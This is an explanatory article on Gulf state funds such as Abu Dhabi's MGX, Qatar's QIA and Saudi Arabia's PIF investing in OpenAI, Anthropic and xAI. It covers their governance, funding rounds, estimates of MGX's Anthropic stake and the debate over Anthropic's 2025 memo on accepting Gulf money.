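# Gulf sovereign investment in frontier AI labs and the influence it could buy

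## Gulf state funds and how AI labs raise money

State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in three American frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. The labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. A state fund is an investment company that a government or ruling family owns or controls, so its purchase makes a government an indirect part-owner of the lab. The government might make money if the shares rise, get information about the lab that outsiders lack, get access to the lab's models or a data center on its own soil, or gain a say in what the lab does. It can get any of these without the others. For example, shares with no vote can still rise greatly in value, and a government can host a lab's computers without owning any of the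 lab. Most of the argument over Gulf money is about how much information, access and influence over the lab come with the financial stake.

### MGX and Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, MGX, holds shares in all three labs. Abu Dhabi is the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the country's president. A state body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, created MGX in March 2024 with two founding partners, Mubadala and G42, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund that invests for the Abu Dhabi government and holds about $385 billion, according to The National's *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities* (2026). G42 is an Abu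 Dhabi AI company in which Mubadala already owned a stake. MGX started with new capital from the government, according to unnamed people in a Bloomberg report that The Edge Malaysia carried.

Judging by its board, MGX is a state fund in the sense used above, whatever its legal form. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, who called MGX "a UAE national champion" at its launch, as Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX* reported. Another director, Jassem Al Zaabi, heads Abu Dhabi's finance department and runs L'imad, a newer state fund under the crown prince. Press descriptions of MGX differ. The Indian broadcaster NDTV describes it as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* describes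 it as state-owned.

MGX's one difference from older Gulf funds is that it also invests other people's money. In mid-2026 it announced that it had closed a $49 billion fund, above its $45 billion target. Reddy, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, quotes the company's statement that the investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe; MGX named none of them. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that they included sovereign wealth funds from the region and pension funds from around the world. NDTV reports that MGX aims to have more than $100 billion under management and to spend around $10 billion a year to get there.

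MGX's outside investors expect their money back, and in October 2026 its board discussed selling some holdings "to provide early liquidity to its investors", according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. This pressure gives MGX a commercial reason not to sacrifice a holding's value for a political favor. But it does little to loosen MGX's control, because a fund's manager usually picks the investments and votes the shares without the outside investors. People outside MGX also can't tell how much of the $49 billion came from other states.

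### Sheikh Tahnoon's several offices

Sheikh Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi as well as security adviser, and MGX is one of several large investors he heads. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) lists him as chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund of about $1 trillion, and of International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate. He also chairs G42 and the state AI council that created MGX. In 2026 he chaired an Investment Affairs Council meeting that reviewed the first-quarter results of the Investment Authority, Mubadala, L'imad and the state oil company, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting*.

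Some of Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses invest in the labs separately from MGX, which he chairs. Lunate, an investment manager with about $115 billion, has put money into OpenAI and is a unit of Chimera, a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, according to The Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate*. An IHC subsidiary, Alpha Dhabi, owns about 24 percent of a fund with interests in SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, as EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026) reported. Counting only MGX's shares therefore understates the exposure of the people around him to the labs.

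His power has limits. He also chaired ADQ, a sovereign fund with $263 billion of assets, until January 2026, when the emirate's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs moved all of it into L'imad, which is chaired by the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. The council did this with a single resolution, which suggests that ownership ultimately rests with the ruling family, whoever chairs the funds.

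Sheikh Tahnoun's combination of jobs is a difficulty for the labs. He advises the UAE on security, so he would have good reason to want to know what a new AI model can do, and he also chairs a company that owns part of the model's maker. Gulf News' *Sheikh Tahnoun, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi*, an older and friendly profile, describes him as managing "a business portfolio that supports the UAE's national security interests and business sector". This is not evidence that information has passed between his offices, but he would be on both sides of any internal barrier between investor and security service. Critics also make surveillance allegations against him and G42, which are part of the case for refusing the money.

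### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and two smaller investors

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages around $580 billion, by the estimate in Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026). The Emir, Qatar's ruler, appoints the fund's board and chief executive and chairs the council that endorses its investment policy. Withdrawals would also need his decision, though QIA reports that the government has never made a withdrawal. The board he named in March 2026 includes the ministers of finance and commerce and the minister of state for energy.

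The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) nevertheless claims to run its own affairs. Its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), filed under a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds, states that QIA invests "on purely economic and financial basis without political considerations". No outside body reviewed the assessment. The claim could be true, since a fund saving for future generations has good reason to want strong returns, and its day-to-day management may well be free of interference. But managers can have that independence even when a ruler picks all of them. The same filing describes QIA as "an engaged and active shareholder" that exercises its votes, so a lab should expect QIA to use any voting shares it holds.

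Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is the Gulf fund closest to its country's ruler. The *Public Investment Fund Law* grants PIF "financial and administrative independence" but requires it to report to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, whose president must also be PIF's chairman. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, holds both posts. The other board members are appointed by royal order. The board must submit its investment strategies and policies to the council before they take effect, and the council can direct changes. The council can also order any action it sees fit after reading the annual report. The law bars directors and staff from disclosing confidential information from their work, but it is hard to say how much that would protect a lab's secrets when the chairman heads the government.

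PIF launched its AI company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 to "operate and invest" across the AI business (PIF, 2025). This includes running its own data centers and models as well as buying stakes in labs. HUMAIN has invested in xAI and could also be a customer, supplier or landlord to labs in general. Aramco, the state oil company, has signed a non-binding plan to buy a significant minority stake in HUMAIN. PIF would keep the majority, so the company would remain under Saudi state control.

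Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, names two more Gulf investors in xAI. Kingdom Holding is the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family, so it is more his own business than an arm of government. The Oman Investment Authority is Oman's sovereign wealth fund.

### Why labs need so much money

Training a frontier model means running a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, and a lab pays for the chips, buildings and electricity before the model earns anything. NDTV puts spending on models, chips and data centers in the tens of billions of dollars. MGX and its partners agreed to buy a single data-center operator, Aligned Data Centers, at a value of about $40 billion. By the middle of 2026, AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in the year, according to the data firm Dealroom, nearly double the total for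 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic took most of it. Few investors can provide that much money. Those that can include large technology companies, the biggest asset managers and sovereign wealth funds, which is how the Gulf became important to the labs.

A private company raises this money in funding rounds. In each round, it issues new shares and sells them to a group of investors, usually at one price. It labels each round with a letter, so Anthropic's Series H followed its Series G. The lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and normally commits one of the larger sums, and the others join on those terms. Very large rounds often have several co-leads. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 but only participated in its $65 billion round in May. Leading a round does not by itself give an investor a board seat.

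A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Investors normally count shares on a fully diluted basis, which includes both existing shares and those that options, notes and similar claims could create. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as is usual, the round's investors together got about 6.7 percent of the company for their $65 billion, and a fund that put in $1 billion got about 0.10 percent. At the same price, 1 percent would cost $9.65 billion, close to everything MGX plans to spend in a year, and its entire $49 billion fund would buy about 5 percent. Earlier investments, made at lower valuations, bought more per dollar. Still, no Gulf fund is likely to buy control of a lab of this size through ordinary share purchases.

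Stakes also shrink when a lab issues new shares. Suppose the lab later sells another $50 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, including the new money. The stake of every shareholder who doesn't buy any shrinks by 5 percent, so the fund's 0.104 percent becomes 0.098 percent. To keep its 0.104 percent, the fund would have to invest about $52 million more.

### What a share can carry

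An investor's rights depend only partly on the size of its stake. Some companies issue shares with extra votes or no votes, and investors negotiate for further rights by contract.

| Right | What it lets the holder do | What a government could gain by it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Help elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the charter | A say, but a very small one at 0.1 percent |
| Board seat | Vote on the company's main decisions and read board papers | A say and information, though a director owes duties to the company |
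| Board observer | Attend board meetings and read the papers, without a vote | Information, and a chance to argue |
| Information right | Receive non-public financial or other information | Anything from quarterly accounts to technical reports, depending on the wording |
| Pro rata right | Buy enough of each new issue to keep the same percentage | Money, and a standing place in later rounds |
| Side letter | Hold the company to private terms that other investors lack | Any of the above, or a commercial promise |

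The side letter is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because the parties seldom publish it. Defenders of Gulf investment often describe it as a passive stake, meaning a holding with no board seat, no say in decisions and no access to non-public technical information. A fund can receive a lab's accounts every quarter and still be passive in this sense, but not if it also receives test results for an unreleased model.

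A stock market listing, when a company first sells shares to the public, changes much of this. Until then, a valuation is the price that a few investors agreed in private. Alpha Dhabi valued its share of the fund mentioned above at about $3.9 billion at the end of June, up from the roughly $2.5 billion it committed in 2022, and most of that gain rested on estimates. Writing in October, before Anthropic's listing, EnterpriseAM expected it to give the market a first public price, and reported that investors had already lowered the valuation they hoped for from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. After a listing, holders can sell their shares, usually once an agreed waiting period has passed. The company must publish accounts and describe its share classes and main risks, so the public gets much of the information that only a few investors previously had a right to see. Private information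 rights and pro rata rights usually lapse, and American securities rules restrict what a listed company may tell favored shareholders. Voting rights and any separate commercial contracts remain in place.

Leverage is an investor's ability to change a company's decisions by what it can give or withhold, with or without formal rights. Neither the table nor a listing prospectus shows it. A fund with 0.1 percent of a lab and no board seat may have invested in the last two rounds and be deciding whether to join the next. The lab's executives would know that when they considered turning down a contract the fund's government wanted, even if nobody mentioned it. The fund has less leverage if the lab could easily find the money elsewhere, as when it has more willing buyers than shares to sell. Leverage also depends on what else the investor controls. In October 2026 EnterpriseAM reported that MGX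 was in talks to join OpenAI's next $30 billion round. G42, which has the same chairman as MGX, is building a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner.

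## What Gulf funds have bought since 2024

Gulf investors have bought into the three labs in at least ten share sales since March 2024. The amount the Gulf buyer itself paid is on the public record for only two of those purchases, $500 million from Mubadala and $3 billion from HUMAIN. In the table below, "disclosed" figures come from a party to the deal or a court filing, and "reported" figures come from journalists, usually citing unnamed people. "Unknown" means that neither gave a figure.

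| Date | Gulf investor | Lab and sale | Whole sale | Investor's own amount | Valuation | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala, through a subsidiary | Anthropic, shares sold by FTX | $884 million | $500 million | About $30 a share | Disclosed |
| October 2024 | MGX | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Unknown | $157 billion | Round disclosed, own amount unknown |
| December 2024 | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | xAI, Series C | $6 billion | Unknown | Not disclosed | Round disclosed, own amounts unknown |
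| 2025 | MGX | OpenAI | $40 billion | Unknown | $300 billion | Round disclosed, own amount unknown |
| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | Unknown | $183 billion | Round disclosed, own amount unknown |
| Early 2026 | MGX, QIA | xAI, Series E | $20 billion | Unknown | Not disclosed | Round disclosed, own amounts unknown |
| Early 2026 | HUMAIN | xAI, Series E | Same $20 billion | $3 billion | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
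| February 2026 | MGX | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | "Hundreds of millions", before the deal closed | $380 billion | Round disclosed, own amount reported |
| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI | $122 billion | Unknown | $852 billion | Round disclosed, own amount unknown |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | Unknown | $965 billion | Round disclosed, own amount unknown |
| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic, stock market listing | $81.3 billion, plus a $26 billion private placement | Unknown | About $1.5 trillion | Sale disclosed, MGX's purchase reported |

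According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Qatar has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia only in xAI. The table leaves out the smaller Abu Dhabi investors, such as Lunate, and any purchase the press didn't report.

### OpenAI and xAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in the October 2024 round, within a few months of MGX's own creation, Trends MENA reported. Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* reports an "additional major investment" in 2025 at the $300 billion valuation but gives no amount. MGX then co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026, which Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) calls its fifth follow-on investment in the company. By that count MGX has invested six times, and the table lists three of those investments.

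Some of the missing purchases were probably secondary ones, in which an investor buys existing shares from employees or earlier backers. Combs (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* that MGX has taken part in large secondary transactions in OpenAI shares. The lab receives no money from such a sale, so the size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to how much the lab has needed the investor's money.

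MGX's percentage of OpenAI is also unknown, but the March round gives a rough sense of scale. If the $852 billion valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together bought about 14 percent of the company. If MGX had put its entire reported annual budget of around $10 billion into the round, it would have bought about 1.2 percent, in addition to the shares it bought earlier, when OpenAI was worth far less.

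The October 2026 talks could increase MGX's stake in OpenAI again. EconoTimes (2026) relayed a Reuters report that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was discussing the same $30 billion round as MGX, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. OpenAI wanted commitments before Anthropic's listing, expected about a month later. The table omits the round because it was still under discussion.

Qatar, Oman and Kingdom Holding were the first Gulf investors in xAI, and Hancock calls them "foundational investors" in its Series C of December 2024. The larger sums came in the $20 billion Series E just over a year later. HUMAIN invested $3 billion, 15 percent of that round, and said it had become a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI.

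HUMAIN held xAI shares only briefly, because SpaceX and xAI merged soon after the investment and its holding converted into SpaceX shares. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If HUMAIN's holding had, hypothetically, doubled in value to $6 billion by then, it would have been about 0.3 percent of SpaceX. The merger therefore turned a significant holding in a lab into a very small one in a company that also makes rockets and runs satellites, although it gave HUMAIN shares that it could eventually sell on the stock market.

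Hancock reports that IHC and Alpha Dhabi, two of the Abu Dhabi companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, bought into SpaceX in 2022. When SpaceX absorbed a frontier lab in the merger, they became part-owners of it without making any new decision.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

Abu Dhabi's first known purchase of Anthropic shares was from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX and its sister trading firm Alameda had paid $500 million for about 8 percent of Anthropic in 2021. After FTX collapsed, the estate's managers sold assets to repay customers, including the Anthropic shares, which were among the few that had risen in value.

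FTX's estate agreed in March 2024 to sell most of its Anthropic shares to two dozen institutions for $884 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024), which drew on court filings. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a wholly owned subsidiary of Mubadala. It agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, about $30 each, which made up 57 percent of the sale by value. The trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds tied to Fidelity bought smaller amounts.

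Saudi investors were reportedly interested too. Anthropic reportedly told the bankers handling the sale that it would not accept Saudi money, citing national security. Semafor describes the early policy more broadly, writing that Anthropic "initially ruled out taking the region's money" on national security and moral grounds. The biggest buyer in the FTX sale was nonetheless Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic could have let Mubadala become a shareholder while still declining to raise money from the Gulf.

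Anthropic first sold new shares to a Gulf fund in September 2025, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an internal memo for accepting such money. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reported that QIA joined the round with more than a dozen other firms. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA was drawn by Anthropic's position in business software and code generation. Semafor did not learn how much QIA invested.

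Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists what investors paid in each round, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026. QIA paid $14.10 a share. Each $1 billion it invested would have bought about 71 million shares, roughly 0.4 percent of Anthropic today. Those shares were worth $6.9 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

MGX followed in February 2026 as one of five co-leads in Anthropic's $30 billion round, which was led by the investment firm Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Amodei had met MGX's representatives on a trip to the Middle East the previous October, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. MGX invested again in May 2026.

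It bought more shares in Anthropic's listing, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the bankers told prospective buyers that existing backers would get priority, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. That priority was valuable because investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale.

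### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

MGX has not published the size of its stake. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the $97.17 closing price on November 19, the first day of trading. Because an unrealized gain is the shares' current value minus what the investor paid, this figure is enough to calculate the fewest shares MGX could own.

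MGX's gain equals its number of shares multiplied by the difference between today's price of $97.17 and the average price it paid. Even if it had paid nothing, it would need about 206 million shares to gain $20 billion ($20 billion ÷ $97.17).

At the $83 listing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which implies about 18.1 billion shares. Business Today reported that $70 a share, from the earlier price range, meant a fully diluted value of $1.26 trillion, which implies 18 billion shares. So 206 million shares are about 1.1 percent of the company.

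That is a minimum because MGX paid for its shares, and the higher the price per share, the more shares it must hold to have made the same gain.

| If MGX's average price was | Price taken from | Shares needed | Part of Anthropic | Total MGX would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The floor | 206 million | 1.1% | Nothing |
| $3.00 | FTX sale, adjusted for the split | 212 million | 1.2% | $0.6 billion |
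| $14.10 | Round of September 2025 | 241 million | 1.3% | $3.4 billion |
| $25.91 | Round of February 2026 | 281 million | 1.6% | $7.3 billion |
| $58.90 | Round of May 2026 | 523 million | 2.9% | $30.8 billion |

The last row is unrealistic because MGX would have had to buy nearly half of the $65 billion round. The true figure is probably between 1.1 and 1.6 percent of the shares, not of the votes. It could change slightly if "about $20 billion" is a generous rounding.

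More is public about GIC's investment in Anthropic than about MGX's. GIC invested more than $4.5 billion in three rounds and owned about 1 percent of the company before the listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*, values the stake at about $15 billion at the listing price. On those figures, GIC's gain at the first day's close was around $13 billion, compared with $20 billion for MGX. MGX must have invested more than GIC or paid less per share.

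This is at odds with earlier press coverage of MGX. A Reuters list of Anthropic's main investors from October 2026, carried by KSL as *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, included GIC but no Gulf fund. After Anthropic's IPO, an MGX spokesperson called the firm "one of the largest institutional investors" in Anthropic (Fitzgerald 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). The estimate supports that claim, at least when investors that also supply Anthropic, such as Google and Amazon, are excluded.

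### Where the $20 billion gain came from

The only reported figure for a payment by MGX itself to Anthropic is much too small to explain the gain. Two days before the February round, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars". At $25.91 a share, even $900 million would have bought only about 35 million shares, or 0.2 percent of Anthropic. The gain on those shares at the first day's close was about $2.5 billion, which leaves about $17.5 billion unexplained.

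The gain can't all have come from the later purchases. A dollar invested in May had earned 65 cents by that close, so to make the whole gain in the May round, MGX would have needed to invest about $27 billion, nearly three times its yearly budget. Shares bought at the listing had gained only 17 percent. MGX might have put far more into the February round than Bloomberg's sources expected, since those talks were not final and the round grew from more than $20 billion to $30 billion. The other possibility is that MGX owned a large block of much cheaper shares.

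Mubadala's FTX purchase is about the right size. Its 16.7 million shares became 167 million after the ten-for-one split, at a cost of $3 each, assuming no other split since 2024. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the windfall from FTX's Anthropic shares at $35 billion, which is roughly consistent with this, allowing for the shares FTX sold outside the March deal. At $97.17 a share, the gain on Mubadala's shares was about $15.7 billion. The $2.5 billion from February brings the total to $18.2 billion, and an investment of about $2.8 billion in the May round would supply the rest. MGX would then own around 249 million shares, or 1.4 percent.

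Some evidence besides the arithmetic supports this. Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake in Anthropic when it co-led the February round, and Bloomberg described that investment as "adding to its commitment". Mubadala bought the shares in the same month that it helped found MGX, so a transfer between the two would have been easy to arrange. MGX's spokesperson also said that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive.

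But no source says that Mubadala transferred the shares. The closest is UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026), published on a promotional site, which says that MGX's investment "builds on" Mubadala's 2024 investment. That could mean that the funds share a portfolio, or only that two related funds each invested. At the time of the February round, EnterpriseAM called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer until then. The 2024 court filings show that this was wrong, but it suggests that nobody had announced an earlier MGX stake. MGX could also have bought cheap shares privately from someone else, or its spokesperson could have counted shares that MGX manages but Mubadala still owns.

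It is likely but not established that MGX's gain includes the FTX shares, and this affects how much of Anthropic the emirate owns. If it does, MGX and Mubadala together could hold around 1.4 percent. If it doesn't, and Mubadala has kept its shares, they own at least 373 million shares, or about 2.1 percent. Neither figure includes the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another of the emirate's state investors, which Fitzgerald also names as a backer.

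In June 2026, before any of these numbers were public, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) judged that the UAE's stake was "relatively small and its influence limited" because MGX had bought in late. Even a 2 percent stake is small as a share of the company. But the claim that MGX bought in late doesn't hold up, because Abu Dhabi had been a shareholder since 2024 and the gain is hard to explain without early shares. A holding worth more than $20 billion is also large for MGX, whose entire outside fund is $49 billion, so MGX has a lot to lose if Anthropic does badly.

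### Stakes in data-center ventures

MGX also owns part of the buildings and equipment that AI companies rent. A group of investors can buy a whole data-center operator, while the Gulf funds hold only small minority stakes in the labs.

Stargate is the largest of these ventures by planned spending. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that the venture intended to spend up to $500 billion on data centers in the United States, with MGX, SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI as equity investors. Universal Asset Owners' *MGX* lists Stargate among the projects that made MGX a central financier of AI construction. MGX has not published the size of its stake or how much it has paid in. Because MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, it can gain from Stargate both as a part owner of the data centers and as a part owner of their tenant.

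MGX also founded a $30 billion partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft to invest in AI infrastructure. BlackRock said in January 2026 that it had raised $12.5 billion for the partnership, according to ServerNews, which also lists Nvidia and xAI among the partnership's backers. The partners' individual shares are not public.

The partnership bought Aligned Data Centers together with MGX itself and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners. MGX therefore owns part of Aligned both directly and through the partnership, but neither percentage is public, so outsiders can't calculate its total stake. In October 2025 the buyers agreed to pay about $40 billion. Quartz (2026) gives that month as the date of completion, but Combs wrote in February 2026 that the purchase was still due to close in the first half of the year. Varghese reports that it has since closed and that the owners have committed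 a further $5 billion to expand the business. As full owners, they can appoint Aligned's managers and set its strategy, which MGX can't do at any of the labs with the stakes estimated here.

In France, MGX is a partner in Campus AI with Nvidia, Bpifrance (the French state investment bank) and Mistral, a French company that trains its own models. They announced a campus near Paris in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. The plan now includes a second site and up to 3 gigawatts across the country. Mistral will get priority access to the computing power, so MGX is helping to supply a competitor of the three labs it part-owns. The partners have not published their ownership shares.

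MGX's $49 billion fund holds two more data-center companies, Khazna in Abu Dhabi and the North American business of Vantage Data Centers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The fund also holds OpenAI and SpaceX, so its outside investors share in any gain or loss on them. It is less clear who shares in the Anthropic gain, because MGX has not said whether the fund holds all of its Anthropic shares, and any that came from Mubadala might not be in it.

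## Anthropic's 2025 memo and the case for taking the money within limits

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although it had once ruled out Gulf money. He wrote in the message, which Wired obtained, that this would enrich "dictators". He didn't welcome Gulf governments as partners, but he was willing to sell them shares on narrow terms while keeping Anthropic's data centers out of their countries.

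### What Anthropic had said and done before

In March 2024, The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic had refused Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company. The refusal was the first public sign of Anthropic's national security objection to Gulf money. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, Anthropic's founders weren't running the sale but had the right to reject buyers. If so, they could also have stopped Mubadala from buying the largest block of shares, and they didn't. Anthropic was therefore already treating Abu Dhabi differently from Saudi Arabia more than a year before the memo.

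In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. In it he wrote that democracies must be able to "set the terms" for the arrival of powerful AI, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. The Decoder quoted this passage beside the memo to show how far his position had moved.

The two texts conflict less on the first reason than they seem to, because a government that owns 1 percent of Anthropic doesn't set the terms for its models. The second reason is harder to reconcile with the memo, because some of the profit from Anthropic's success would go to governments whose rulers Amodei called dictators.

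Dario Amodei's public campaigning in 2025 was mostly about hardware. He called for controls on exporting AI chips to China and drew a public rebuke from Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). The memo relies on the same view, that the danger lies in giving an authoritarian government AI hardware.

Anthropic had taken money before from someone it didn't fully trust. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among its early backers, and Amodei told Big Technology that he saw enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud, and nobody has reported that he swayed Anthropic's decisions. This is a point in favor of the memo's plan, which also relies on taking an investor's money while withholding power. But FTX collapsed within about two years of investing, so Anthropic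 never learned how the arrangement would have worked over several more funding rounds.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, Amodei's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Investors in the Gulf have $100 billion or more that could go into AI.
2. Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.
3. Rival labs already take Gulf money, and nobody is stopping them, so a lab that refuses alone falls behind.
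4. Selling a government a narrowly financial stake is different from placing data centers in its country or giving it a say in the company.
5. Anthropic should therefore seek the money and refuse the rest.

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes Amodei as putting the region's capital at "easily $100B or more" and writing that staying at the frontier is "substantially harder" without it.

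Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by becoming increasingly involved with the Middle East. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that he blamed the United States for failing to prevent it. Amodei would have preferred that companies refuse together, but he wrote that without a joint refusal Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Huang traveled with President Trump on his May 2025 tour of the Gulf, Kurko notes, and Anthropic was absent.

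The fourth step limits the investments to ones that are "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. As described, this is a passive stake. Amodei thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments the hardware that AI depends on, but he had no such objection to selling them the product. Tangermann quotes him as calling commercial sales in the region a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models.

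The argument also assumes that the world is better off if Anthropic in particular stays at the frontier, a premise the five steps leave out. Without it, the first three steps show only that the money is good for Anthropic. Amodei has defended this premise elsewhere as a "race to the top", arguing that a leading lab that adopts good safety practices puts pressure on the others to copy them. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that being the leading company mattered because it could "pull the ecosystem along with us". Big Technology gives the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the training and release of models to their risks and inspired similar policies at other labs. Readers who doubt that Anthropic improves the industry have little reason to accept the memo's conclusion.

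Gulf money is an awkward case for this theory. Amodei said in the same interview that labs which behave well make the others look bad. Anthropic could have set that example by continuing to refuse Gulf money, but it chose not to. In its defense, it had declined to raise money from the region through 2024 and the first half of 2025, and neither OpenAI nor xAI followed. Both had sold shares to Gulf funds by the end of 2024. After more than a year without persuading any other lab, Anthropic could reasonably ask how long it should keep turning the money down.

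### The costs Amodei admitted

Amodei called the enrichment of dictators "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". He defended taking the money by saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. It is difficult, since almost any company has some customers or shareholders who do harm, but it is also much stricter than the principle at issue. A narrower rule, such as not selling shares to dictatorships, is easy to state and not especially hard to follow. Anthropic had followed something like it until then, and the main difficulty was the lost funding.

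He also conceded that purely financial investors could still gain influence. The "implicit promise of investing in future rounds", as Kurko quotes him, could give them "some soft power" and make their later requests harder to refuse. A company could therefore give up a principle gradually, without ever deciding to. It might accept a modest investment on strict terms, come to expect the next one, and then find that refusing a small favor puts a much larger sum at risk.

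Amodei also wrote that he worried Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments "without agreeing to some of these other things". This admission damages his case the most, because the first two steps of his argument rest on the size of the pool, $100 billion or more, while the fourth depends on taking only the part that comes without conditions. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how large that part is. If it were only a few billion dollars, Anthropic would accept the moral and reputational harm in return for a sum that other investors might have supplied.

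Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy. He treated them as a "comms headache" and blamed the press for looking for hypocrisy without understanding the substance. The criticism came as soon as the memo leaked. Some of it was about more than public relations, because a lab that asks governments to keep AI hardware from authoritarian states loses credibility if it takes money from those states. Amodei could answer that he had asked governments only to control chips and data centers, not to bar Gulf investors from buying shares.

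### Did Anthropic need the money in 2025?

The second step was plausible at the time. Big Technology reported in July 2025 that Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and was "running out of options for bigger checks". The company expected to lose about $3 billion that year. Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led its previous round, had wired $1 billion, one of the firm's largest checks ever. Venture firms of that size can't finance a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars.

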